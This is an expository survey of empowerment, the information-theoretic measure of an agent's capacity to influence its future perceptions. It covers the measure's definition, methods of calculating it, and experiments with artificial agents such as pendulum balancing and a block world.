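# Empowerment as an objective for agents and humans: influence under uncertainty and perfect control of a closed environment

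## What empowerment measures and where the idea came from

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions could influence what it later perceives. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as a bacterium, a robot or a person. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in 2005. They were looking for a drive that could guide organisms and machines with no particular task. Researchers have since used it to steer artificial agents, to explain how children and adults explore, and to give AI assistants the objective of leaving people more able to act.

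All of these uses raise the question of whether an agent is better off with perfect control of a small closed world or uncertain influence over a large open one. Someone alone in a room where every switch works has perfect control, while someone who raises a child or runs for office has uncertain influence. Empowerment measures both on the same scale. It rises with the variety of results an agent can bring about and falls as those results become less reliable, so neither situation automatically scores higher. Whether the scores match how people would rank the two lives is harder to settle, and depends on exactly what goes into the calculation.

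### The loop of acting and perceiving

An agent's sensors register something about the world, and the agent picks an action. The action and the current state of the world together determine what happens next, or at least affect the probabilities, and the sensors then register something about the result. Researchers call this cycle the perception-action loop. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) describes it with three variables for each time step: the sensor reading S, the action A, and the rest of the system R, which includes the environment. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a review of the field's first years, adds a fourth variable for memory, since many agents act on more than their latest reading.

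Within the loop, an agent can influence its own future perceptions only along the route from A through R to a later S. Klyubin and his co-authors treated that route as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The action is the message, the world is the wire, and the agent is first the sender and later the receiver. The agent's influence can then be measured by how much information the channel can carry, which engineers already knew how to calculate.

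### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

The answer needs three quantities from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable X before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A wheel of fortune with eight equal sectors has an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find out where it stopped.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is the entropy of Y minus the entropy that remains once X is known:

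I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

If a light switch is up half the time and always controls the lamp, the switch and the lamp share 1 bit of information, because you can tell from the switch whether the lamp is on. The force of a player's push on a fair wheel and the sector where the wheel stops share no information, however uncertain the sector is.

Mutual information has two drawbacks as a measure of influence. It is symmetric, so the lamp carries as much information about the switch as the switch does about the lamp. It also depends on how often the sender happens to use each signal. Channel capacity deals with both by taking the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities achieves:

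C = max I(X;Y), over all distributions p(x)

A dimmer dial with eight settings, each giving a visibly different brightness, has a capacity of 3 bits. If the owner leaves it on the lowest setting for ten years, the mutual information between dial and lamp over those years is zero, but the capacity is still 3 bits. Capacity is also a causal quantity, because it assumes a sender who can set X at will. Salge and colleagues stress that one has to intervene on the action and see what follows, rather than only observe actions and outcomes together. For example, the position of a barometer needle carries information about a coming storm, but holding the needle still does not prevent the storm.

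### The 2005 definition

Empowerment is this capacity applied to the loop. Take n actions in a row, starting at time t, as the message, and the sensor reading n steps later as what arrives:

E = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ), over all distributions p(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁)

Empowerment is the most information that a later sensor reading could give about an agent's actions, if the agent chose those actions to maximize that information. It is measured in bits, over a horizon of n steps. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has zero empowerment. An agent that can reliably bring about two results and tell them apart has one bit.

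*Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a primer on information-theoretic utility measures, gives the formula unchanged some twenty years later, but researchers define its terms differently. The 2005 version is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes the whole action sequence in advance and does not adjust it to what it observes along the way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop version, in which later actions may depend on what the agent has observed so far, and it measures influence on the states of the world instead of on a sensor. The choice between states and a sensor matters a good deal unless the agent sees the whole state, in which case the two coincide.

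### A drive that needs no external reward

People who build adaptive systems usually have to design a new utility function, a score that ranks situations, for every task. Klyubin and his co-authors wondered how nature avoids this. Selection by death is a poor way to learn behaviour because an animal cannot learn from a fatal mistake, and populations are tiny compared with the number of possible behaviours. Homeostasis, which keeps things like temperature or blood sugar steady, is a general mechanism, but each lineage has to evolve its own list of things to hold steady.

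*Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, therefore proposed that there is a utility function that is both local and universal. An individual could get immediate feedback from a local function without global knowledge of the world or an endless history, and a universal function would have the same definition for any body in any niche. The paper's examples were the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account, which have little in common except that an increase in any of them opens up more options. It also cited the board game Othello, where players made a strategic breakthrough when they began to value mobility, the number of moves open to them.

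Counting moves is too crude for most situations, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results. Channel capacity accounts for both. The paper describes maximising it as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

Salge and colleagues illustrate the intuition with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without simulating the rest of their lives with and without it. Salge and colleagues call the benefit preparedness and treat it as a proxy for future fitness. They then state the behavioural empowerment hypothesis, which holds that evolution has produced organisms that, in the absence of specific goals, behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. The weak form of the hypothesis requires only that organisms behave this way. A stronger form, which they do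 not propose for living things, holds that the organism actually computes its empowerment.

Even the weak form of the hypothesis was more a research programme than a finding. Its proponents concede that the work they survey is not conclusive and that the hypothesis, as generally worded, may not be testable until someone applies it to a particular case. It is also hard to test because a dead animal has zero empowerment, so nearly anything an animal does to stay alive also protects its options and will look like support for the hypothesis. The informative cases are those where keeping options open conflicts with some other good, as when a safe, fed animal gives up comfort to have more options.

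### What the agent could do, and what it could notice

Most of the later arguments depend on two features of the definition. The first is that empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does, so the owner who never touches the dimmer still has all 3 bits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggest imagining the agent with its controller removed, leaving only an "empty shell" of body, sensors and actuators, and then feeding that shell independent random actions.

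The action probabilities that attain the maximum are therefore a way to score a state, not a plan. An agent driven by empowerment moves towards situations where the maximum is high. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* applies the same distinction to humans, stating that the maximising distribution does not model what the person will do.

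*Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, distinguishes three senses of what an agent "could" do. Objective empowerment is the control an agent could have in principle, given how the environment really works. Subjective empowerment is the control the agent believes it has. What the paper calls true empowerment is what the agent can actually do, and this is usually less, because an agent with preferences will never choose some of the actions that are physically open to it. Suppose the dimmer's owner cannot stand bright light. The classic definition still includes all eight settings. A definition that accounts for her preferences would include fewer, but then a person with very firm tastes would count as having little power, which also seems wrong.

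Second, only influence that the agent can perceive adds to its empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues chose this deliberately, following the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals see the world in terms of what they can perceive and do in it. For example, turning a page with the left hand is the same act as turning it with the right if only the visible page matters, but a different act if the feel of the hand matters too. Because the distinction depends on what the agent senses, no outside judge is needed. This also has odd consequences, which Klyubin and colleagues accepted. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire at will, but the neuron adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly.

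One of their grid-world simulations shows this effect. An agent that can push a box has more empowerment near it, up to 7.79 bits over five steps, compared with 5.93 bits far away. When Klyubin and colleagues removed the box from the agent's sensor, this advantage vanished everywhere, although the agent could still push the box. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves more generally that sensing limits empowerment in deterministic worlds. Capacity over observations matches capacity over the world only if the agent can tell apart the end states it would use. An agent can therefore gain empowerment either by reaching more states or by distinguishing more of the states it can already reach. By this measure, a donor who will never learn what her money did gains no empowerment from its effects, however many lives it changed.

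### How it differs from curiosity and from reward

Empowerment is an intrinsic motivation, a drive that an agent generates for itself instead of receiving from a task. The best-known intrinsic motivation is curiosity. One popular form of it rewards the agent for prediction error, so surprising observations earn the most reward. This works well until the agent meets something it can never learn to predict, which is called the noisy TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this by putting a television in a nine-room virtual maze and giving the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning to reach the goal, though some agents eventually reached it.

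Empowerment gives the television a different value. Suppose there are nine channels and the button always jumps to one of the other eight at random. Each press yields 3 bits of surprise, indefinitely. But over one step the button gives only 1 bit of empowerment, because the picture reveals only whether the agent pressed it, and adding channels would not change that. A remote with nine working number keys would give about 3.2 bits of empowerment, and a television that flickers regardless of what the agent does gives none.

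Noise does not trap every kind of curious agent. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, describe the noisy TV as a failure of systems that seek information gain, which is too broad. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, show that expected surprise has two parts: what an observation teaches about how the environment works, and the randomness that would remain if the agent already knew all of that. Only the second part keeps an agent watching the static. Rewards for learning progress, the improvement in the agent's predictions, give nothing for pure noise. In an experiment with random and predictable sequences of handwritten digits, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that such a reward fell to zero for both kinds after about 150 steps.

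Empowerment and learning-progress rewards differ most in a small world that the agent has fully learned and fully controls. The learning-progress reward disappears there because nothing is left to learn, while empowerment stays as high as the agent's control allows. Salge and colleagues also observe that an agent with high empowerment in its current state has no reason, by this measure, to explore, even if it knows little about its environment. They regard the two drives as complements.

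Empowerment does not depend on reward in the ordinary sense either. A lever gives an agent one bit of empowerment whether it selects between two meals or two painful shocks, provided the agent can tell the results apart. An agent that maximises empowerment will also pass over a goal its designers care about if reaching that goal leaves the agent with few options.

### The everyday words

In social and political speech, to empower people is to give them rights, resources, standing or confidence, often relative to someone who had more. The technical term overlaps with this, as the founders' examples of money and rank suggest, but it does not account for fairness or legitimacy. Gaining the right to vote is a standard case of political empowerment, but measured in bits, it adds almost nothing to a voter's influence over the result she later reads, because one ballot in a large electorate almost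 never changes that result.

"Agency" is harder to define, because philosophers disagree about whether it requires intentions, responsiveness to reasons, free will, or some mixture. A working definition that doesn't take sides is that a person has agency to the extent that she forms purposes of her own and acts on them in a world where her actions make a difference. Empowerment captures much of the part about acting, because it measures the difference her actions could make. The formula has no term for purposes, so someone who has stopped wanting anything gets the same score as someone with the same options who still wants something.

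## How empowerment is calculated and what noise does to it

An agent in an open field and the same agent in a cupboard have the same body and the same actions, but very different options. A useful measure has to score the two situations separately, so researchers calculate empowerment for one starting state at a time. Let r be that state, Aⁿ the sequence of the agent's next n actions, and S the sensor reading after the last of them. Then:

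Eₙ(r) = max I(Aⁿ ; S | r) = max [H(S | r) − H(S | Aⁿ, r)], over all distributions p(aⁿ)

The first term measures the variety of results the agent can produce, and the second subtracts the noise. The only facts about the world the calculation uses are the probabilities of each final reading, given r and each possible sequence of actions.

### Counting outcomes

In a deterministic world each sequence of actions has exactly one result, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when every reachable result is equally likely, and the formula then reduces to the logarithm of a count:

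Eₙ(r) = log₂ (number of distinguishable results the agent can reach in n steps)

An agent on a grid can step north, south, east or west or stay put, and it senses which cell it is in. Two steps allow 5 × 5 = 25 sequences, but many end in the same cell, as north-then-east and east-then-north do. Away from walls, the 25 sequences reach 13 different cells, so two-step empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. In a corner, where walls block two of the four directions, the agent can reach only 6 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. With five steps away from walls, it can reach 61 cells, which gives log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits, the same value the box-pushing agent had when it was far from the box.

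Klyubin and colleagues calculated five-step empowerment for each cell of a ten-by-ten maze. It ranged from 3.46 bits, where the agent could reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits, where it could reach 46. Because the scale is logarithmic, doubling the number of possible results adds one bit, whether from one to two or from 500 to 1,000.

### What noise costs

Suppose now that actions sometimes fail. A switch has two settings, on and off, and each works 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The best the agent can do is to use both settings equally often, so that the lamp is on half the time and H(S) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the setting is still slightly unsure about the lamp, by an amount that the binary entropy function gives:

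h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Since h(0.1) is 0.47, the switch provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of empowerment, so failing one time in ten removes almost half of the 1 bit that a perfect switch provides. A switch that works 99% of the time provides 0.92 bits, and one that works 75% of the time provides 0.19. At 50%, the lamp no longer depends on the switch, so empowerment is zero.

When the switch works less than 50% of the time, the score rises again. A switch that does the opposite of its label nine times in ten also provides 0.53 bits, because an agent that knows about the fault can use the other setting. The formula measures controllability, meaning how reliably an outcome follows from the chosen action.

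For any fixed set of k outcomes, empowerment is at most log₂ k, and it reaches that maximum only if the agent can bring about each outcome with certainty. Reliable control therefore scores highest, and uncertainty about the result can only lower the score, even if a person might enjoy the surprise or challenge.

Having more possible outcomes can outweigh the effect of noise on empowerment, depending on how much noise there is. Suppose an agent can aim at any of eight outcomes, hits its target 70% of the time, and otherwise lands on one of the other seven at random. Its empowerment is 1.28 bits, more than the 1 bit of the perfect two-way switch. If it hits its target only half the time, its empowerment falls to 0.60 bits, less than that of the switch.

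Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) point out in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that an agent has to rely on its own model of the world, so a region it has barely explored may look noisy only because the model is poor. The agent would then avoid a region that might offer many options.

Other agents can also be a source of noise. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat each agent's actions as a signal to its own future and everyone else's actions as interference. The noise an agent faces is its sensor noise plus the effects of whatever its neighbours might do. In this model, one person's freedom to act reduces another's empowerment wherever they both affect the same things, even if the second person welcomes what the first does.

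### Why the calculation uses the best case

Assuming that the agent picks all its actions equally often makes the mutual information simpler to calculate, but it can understate the agent's influence. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses evenly, the result is nearly always the same, and the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats (a nat, the unit used with natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits), even though the agent can choose between two outcomes. Channel capacity is calculated with the action probabilities that maximize mutual information. Here, that means giving the odd action half of the probability, which yields 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

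The difference between empowerment and the score for equally likely sequences grows with the horizon when there are more ways to fail than to succeed. A second example from the same paper has three states and two actions, and one state is a trap that the agent can never leave. From one of the other states, a single step can lead to two distinct outcomes. Over five steps there are 32 possible sequences, and most of them end in the trap. Jung and his co-authors convert the scores from logarithms into an effective number of outcomes. This number falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five when sequences are equally likely, but empowerment stays at 2 for every horizon.

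Empowerment therefore counts an outcome fully even if only one action sequence in a thousand leads to it. This is reasonable for an agent that knows its world well, but it overstates the influence of an agent that could only find the right sequence by luck.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

When there is noise, no simple count gives the answer, and someone has to find the best action probabilities by search. The standard method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972. It starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly:

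1. Give every action sequence the same probability. Other starting points also work, provided none of the probabilities is zero, because the algorithm only multiplies probabilities and cannot revive a zero.
2. Work out how likely each result is overall: p(s) = Σ p(a) p(s | a).
3. For each sequence, measure how far its results depart from that overall pattern: d(a) = Σ p(s | a) ln [p(s | a) / p(s)].
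4. Multiply each sequence's probability by e to the power d(a), then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one.
5. Recalculate p(s) and d(a). The average of d(a) under the new probabilities is the current estimate of empowerment, in nats. Repeat from step 4 until the estimate stops changing.

In the example with 100 actions, d is 0.01 for each of the 99 ordinary actions and ln 100, or about 4.6, for the odd one. Step 4 multiplies the odd action's probability of 0.01 by 100, which makes 1. It multiplies each of the other 99 probabilities by about 1.01, and together they also add up to 1. After rescaling, the odd action has half the probability and the other 99 share the other half, so a single pass finds the answer.

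The calculation takes longer in noisy worlds. Suppose action A always turns a lamp on, while action B turns it off half the time and otherwise leaves it on. The first pass cuts B's probability from 50% to 46%, and later passes bring it down to 40%, where the agent's empowerment is 0.32 bits. The less reliable action ends up with less weight, but it keeps some because the agent would have no influence without it. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) shows that the error shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of passes.

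### Approximations for large and continuous worlds

The algorithm has to consider every sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With five actions to choose from at each step, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten. On the open grid, those ten-step sequences end in only 221 different cells.

Salge, Glackin and Polani exploit this mismatch through sparse sampling. They try a random selection of sequences, count the different results, and take the logarithm of that count. In a deterministic world, each sequence needs to be tried only once because it always leads to the same result. They tested the method on artificial worlds with ten possible results, averaging over 1,000 trials for each sample size. The estimates approached the true value from below.

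How fast they do so depends on how evenly random sequences spread over the results. If all ten results are equally likely, 50 samples will usually find every one. If one result comes up 91% of the time and the other nine 1% each, Salge and colleagues' formula implies that 100 samples will find only about seven of the ten. Sparse sampling misses rare options, which capacity is meant to detect. In the 100-action problem, 50 random tries have a 40% chance of finding the action that matters. The method also fails under noise, because reaching a result once does not show that the agent can reach it again.

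In a continuous world, empowerment can only be calculated meaningfully if noise limits how finely the agent can tell results apart. If an agent could set a dial to any real number and read the result exactly, a single action could carry unlimited information, and empowerment would be infinite. Dividing the continuum into bins is a crude way to impose a limit, and it can create differences that do not exist. In an example from the 2013 review by Salge, Glackin and Polani, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while the calculation rounds its position to whole numbers. The agent appears to have more influence at 1.5 than at 1.0, because a single step from 1.5 can change the rounded value.

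Jung and colleagues avoid bins by assuming that the results of each action follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve, and drawing random samples from it. This method can handle complicated relations between actions and results, but the computation per pass grows with the square of the number of action sequences. Their applications had to run offline, so the method can't be used on a robot that must decide in real time.

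A faster method replaces the world, near the current state, with a linear channel:

S = TA + Z

Here the matrix T describes how small changes in the actions shift the sensor reading, and Z is Gaussian noise. A standard matrix decomposition splits this into separate channels that do not interfere with each other. Each has a gain gᵢ, which measures how strongly it transmits relative to its noise, and the agent has a limited amount of power P to divide among them:

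E = max Σ ½ log₂ (1 + gᵢPᵢ), with Σ Pᵢ ≤ P

The rule for dividing the power is called water-filling because it resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. The best channel is the deepest part and fills first, and the other channels get power only when the water reaches them. With gains of 4 and 1, the first 0.75 units of power go to the stronger channel, and any further power splits evenly between the two. Shah and colleagues use an up-to-date version of this method. They linearise the world around the path it would take if the agent did nothing, assume that the trial actions have a Gaussian distribution, add sensor noise, and apply water-filling.

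The linear approximation is fast, but it blurs the moment at which a new option appears, such as a box coming within reach. Someone also has to choose the power limit, and that choice can change which states score best. In the review's pendulum example, raising the limit created a new ridge of high empowerment around the point where the pendulum hangs at rest. With little power only the strongest channel matters, but with more power a state with several moderately good channels can score higher than a state with one excellent channel. According to the review, real motors have hard upper and lower limits rather than an energy budget that they can divide freely.

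Variational lower bounds can deal with still larger worlds, such as those that an agent sees through a camera. Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende brought them to empowerment in 2015, using neural networks. The idea is to train a decoder, q, that looks at the starting state and the result and guesses which actions the agent took. For any decoder,

I(Aⁿ ; S | r) ≥ average of [ln q(aⁿ | s, r) − ln p(aⁿ | r)]

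If the agent's actions have distinct results, a good decoder can infer the action from the result, and the right-hand side is high. Leibfried and colleagues explain that the two sides are equal when the decoder's probabilities exactly match the true ones. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm alternates between finding the perfect decoder for the current action probabilities and finding the best action probabilities for the current decoder. A neural network only approximates the perfect decoder, so with this method we no longer know how far the estimate is from the true value. A low score may mean that the agent has little influence, or that the network is a poor decoder.

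### Horizon and sensors

Even an exact calculation depends on the number of steps, and over a short horizon a small closed world can score as high as a large open one. In the middle of a closed room of three by three cells, the grid agent can reach five cells in one step, which gives it 2.32 bits, the same as in an open field. Over two steps it has 3.17 bits in the room and 3.70 in the field. Over ten steps it still has 3.17 bits in the room, but 7.79 in the field.

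A very long horizon can also hide differences. In a ten-by-ten maze, an agent with 100 steps can get from anywhere to anywhere, so every cell has the same empowerment, log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits. The review calls this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the gods who could do everything but had to act through limited humans to get involved in anything interesting. A horizon of a few steps is often a good guide to the whole environment. In the maze, cells with high five-step empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to all other cells. This isn't guaranteed, because the world may change completely just beyond the agent's horizon.

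The choice of sensors can also make empowerment the same everywhere. If an agent could sense every action it had taken, every sequence of actions would count as a different result, whatever the world was like. Such an agent would have 11.6 bits of empowerment over five steps even when facing a blank wall, about twice as much as the ordinary agent has in an open field. A designer can also leave sensors out on purpose. For example, if only the location sensor counts, empowerment measures the agent's influence over where it will be.

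Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about its starting state. On an endless grid with four moves and no noise, an agent that knows its position has 2 bits of empowerment over one step. If it has no idea where it started, its position afterwards gives no information about which move it made, so its empowerment, calculated from what it knows, is zero. Knowing the starting state can raise empowerment but never lower it.

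### Fixed plans and plans that react

All the calculations above are open-loop, which means the agent commits to its whole sequence of actions at the start. This can badly understate its influence. Suppose a lamp's switch is rewired at random before each use, so that "up" is as likely to mean off as on, and an indicator shows the current wiring. The agent's open-loop empowerment is zero, because it has to choose a setting before the wiring changes, but if it can look at the indicator first, it has complete control of the lamp and one bit of empowerment.

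Closed-loop actions are harder to score, because they also respond to what the agent observes, and mutual information does not separate the two directions. A notebook of hourly weather readings, for example, shares a great deal of information with the weather but has no effect on it. The information theorist James Massey proposed a remedy in 1990. Directed information is a form of mutual information for sequences that counts only influence running forward in time from one sequence to the other. If each action Aₜ comes just before the observation Sₜ, the directed information from actions to observations is

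I(Aⁿ → Sⁿ) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ ; Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁), summed over t from 1 to n

Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation beyond what earlier observations revealed. In the notebook example, every term from the notebook to the weather is zero, but the directed information from the weather to the notebook is high.

Philippe Capdepuy suggested in 2010 that directed information could simplify the calculation of closed-loop empowerment, and he showed in an example that feedback increases it. The 2013 review nevertheless expected feedback to make little difference in most situations. Two of its three authors later helped to identify situations in which it makes a large one. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, define a feedback-aware measure:

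E(s₀) = max I(Sₙ ; A₀, …, Aₙ₋₁, S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁ | s₀), over all policies

The maximum now runs over policies, rules that choose each action based on everything the agent has done and observed since the start. Tiomkin and his co-authors extended the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find this maximum by adjusting one policy for each step in turn. In a deterministic world the new measure equals open-loop empowerment, because the agent can predict every observation and so learns nothing from it.

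The main demonstration is a grid with a bridge three cells long, water on both sides, and a large open area at the far end. At each step the wind may move the agent to a random neighbouring cell (with 30% probability in the main example), and an agent in the water can do nothing more. Most fixed action sequences that start on the near side end in the water. Open-loop empowerment therefore falls towards the middle of the bridge and rises only beyond it, so an agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest open-loop empowerment never crosses. Process empowerment accounts for the agent's ability to correct its course after each gust, and it rises steadily across the bridge. Averaged over the whole grid, both measures fall as the wind gets stronger, but open-loop empowerment falls faster.

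In two further tests, the agent mixed moves that raised its empowerment with moves from a simple planner made for an easier version of the task. In a hallway with a horseshoe-shaped obstacle, both open-loop and process empowerment guided the agent around the obstacle when there was no noise, but only process empowerment did so with a 20% chance of a random move. On a racetrack where the planner sometimes steered off the road, process empowerment kept the agent on the track at 25% noise, while open-loop empowerment almost completely failed.

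Tiomkin and colleagues designed these small grids to bring out the difference, so the results show that feedback can matter a great deal, but not how often it does. Policies also take more work to calculate than fixed sequences, and the method does not yet cover continuous worlds.

A more basic difficulty is that process empowerment includes the intermediate observations along with the actions. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a lamp will come on, and the agent sees the coin but cannot affect the lamp. The coin predicts the lamp perfectly, so the agent's process empowerment is one bit even though it has no influence. Directed information from its actions would be zero. Tiomkin and his co-authors acknowledge that their measure includes randomness from the world. They describe a version that would count only the effect of the actions while still letting the agent react to what it sees, but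 they do not yet have an equally convenient algorithm for it.

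## What artificial agents do when they maximise their own empowerment

At each step, an agent that maximises its own empowerment predicts which state each available action would lead to, estimates the empowerment of those states, and takes the action with the highest estimate. If an action could lead to several states, the agent averages their empowerment. In continuous worlds, it usually moves in the direction in which empowerment rises fastest.

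The agent does not use the action probabilities that define the empowerment score when it chooses an action. Suppose it has to leave a hall through one of five doors, four of which open into separate cupboards and one into a courtyard. The hall's one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, calculated with all five doors equally likely. An agent that acted on those probabilities would walk into a cupboard four times out of five, while an agent that follows the decision rule always goes to the courtyard, where it will have the most options next. Leibfried and colleagues treat these as two separate uses of empowerment, in which an agent either makes its actions as informative as possible about the next state or seeks out states from which it can reach many others.

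### Balancing a pendulum without a reward

The standard demonstration is a pendulum with a motor at its pivot that is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth until it has enough energy to reach the top. Engineers normally reward the agent when the pendulum is close to vertical. An agent that maximises empowerment gets no such reward, but it still swings the pendulum up and balances it. From the upright position, small torques lead to a wide range of later positions because the pendulum can fall either way and gravity amplifies a slight push, whereas gravity works against every push when the pendulum hangs down.

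In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023), an agent controlled a pendulum with at most 1 newton-metre of torque. Under three versions of the measure, it brought the pendulum upright after about 13, 10 and 10 seconds, then held it there with very small torques. Earlier controllers by Jung and colleagues did the same. According to the 2013 review, the method also works for riding a bicycle and for a double pendulum with its motor at the middle joint. It needs a model of the dynamics only around the path the agent takes, whereas traditional reinforcement learning must learn a value for every region of the state space.

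The agent can learn the dynamics from experience instead of being given them in advance. Jung and colleagues did this, and later researchers did it with neural networks. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) reports reliable swing-ups with this approach. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) compared empowerment with two ordinary rewards for balancing a pole hinged to a moving cart. The first reward rose steadily as the pole approached vertical, and the second was given only when the pole was within 18 degrees of vertical. Empowerment led to similar final performance, and the agent learned about as fast as with the first reward.

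These results are old, and they come from a favourable case. The upright position people want for the pendulum happens to be where empowerment is highest. An agent with the same objective would be useless to someone who wanted the pendulum to hang still.

### Rebuilding a block world

Salge and colleagues asked in 2014 whether empowerment could also lead an agent to change its surroundings. The agent's world resembled Minecraft. It could move, pick up or put down one block at a time, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. It estimated empowerment by sparse sampling, using 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and counting only the different locations it reached.

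In their first experiment, Salge and colleagues gave the same decision rule to agents with three different bodies. Each agent's world was three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the bottom five levels. After 1,000 turns, an agent that could climb one block had usually dug down and used the earth to build staircases. A flying agent, for which blocks were only obstacles, had cleared a shaft through the middle. An agent that could not climb mostly stayed where it was, because it could never get out of a hole. When they swapped the bodies, the climber and the flyer each had less empowerment in the world the other had built.

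In a second experiment, a stream of deadly lava separated the agent from a larger area. The agent usually picked up a block one step back from the lava, placed it over the stream and crossed. It had no goal of reaching the other side. It compared only states one action away, but each state's score covered the next 15 actions, so carrying a block towards the stream already raised the score. In a third experiment, lava spread across the whole surface. Some agents built an island, others dug a cave and sealed it, and others stopped the flow with dams and trenches. None died in about 50 trials. The agents had no penalty for death, but dying would have left them with no empowerment.

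The agents had a perfect model of a world without noise, which makes long-term planning far easier. The experiments show that one simple objective can produce different, sensible structures for different bodies, but they do not show that an agent could produce such structures while still learning how its world works.

### Adding empowerment to a reward

Many tasks give a reward only at the end, so an agent that starts with random actions may never find it. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, tried to address this with a bonus inspired by empowerment. Their agent trained two networks to predict its next observation, only one of which received the agent's latest action as input. The bonus was the difference between their errors, which is large when the action affected the next observation. They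 compared this agent with one given a bonus for novel observations and one given no bonus, over ten runs of each task. The table gives the average number of frames before success, counting each unsuccessful run as ten million frames.

| Task | No bonus | Novelty bonus | Empowerment-inspired bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms to a goal | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Fetch a key and unlock a door | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
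| Fetch a key from one room to reach a ball in another | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

Both bonuses helped a great deal in the first task, but the novelty bonus helped more. In the second task, the differences were not statistically significant. In the third, the empowerment-inspired agent was faster than the other two. The empowerment-inspired bonus is only loosely tied to channel capacity. Massari and colleagues need three assumptions to connect them, and even then the bonus tracks the influence of the actions the agent takes, which cannot exceed its empowerment.

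Leibfried and colleagues put reward and empowerment into a single Bellman equation. Such an equation defines the value of a state as the best the agent can get now plus the discounted value of where it ends up:

V(s) = max over π and q of the average of [αR(s, a) + β ln (q(a | s′, s) / π(a | s)) + γV(s′)]

Here R is the reward, π is the agent's policy, and q is the probability of the action inferred from the states before and after it. The logarithm is high on average when the next state reveals which action the agent took. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. With α = 1 and β = 0 this is ordinary reward maximisation, while with α = 0 and β = 1 the agent maximises the discounted sum of its one-step empowerment over its whole future. Leibfried and colleagues proved that the equation has a unique solution and that repeated updates converge to it.

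Leibfried and colleagues then used simulated robots to test two algorithms based on the equation. The algorithms sped up early learning on pendulum tasks and on some harder ones, including a four-legged robot and a humanoid, but did not consistently beat the strongest standard method. The researchers were not surprised, because a task may reward states with little empowerment. For instance, a robot that has to park in a narrow bay gives up most of its freedom of movement when it succeeds. They suggested changing the balance between reward and empowerment during training.

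### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Skill discovery, a related technique, trains an agent on a whole set of behaviours without any external reward. At the start of each episode, a program draws a skill z at random and tells the agent which one it is. A second network, the observer, sees only the resulting states and guesses the skill. The agent's reward is

r = log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z)

where q is the probability that the observer gives to the correct skill and p is how often the program draws it. With eight equally likely skills, the agent earns nothing if the observer can only guess and 3 bits if the observer is certain. The agent therefore learns skills that lead to visibly different states. Benjamin Eysenbach and his co-authors popularised this design in 2018.

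On average, the reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states. This is the variational bound on empowerment, with a skill replacing the fixed sequence of actions. A skill can respond to what the agent observes, so the bound measures closed-loop influence. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) points out that closed-loop empowerment measures what an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent can do, and finds no earlier work that used the connection with skills to maximise empowerment at scale.

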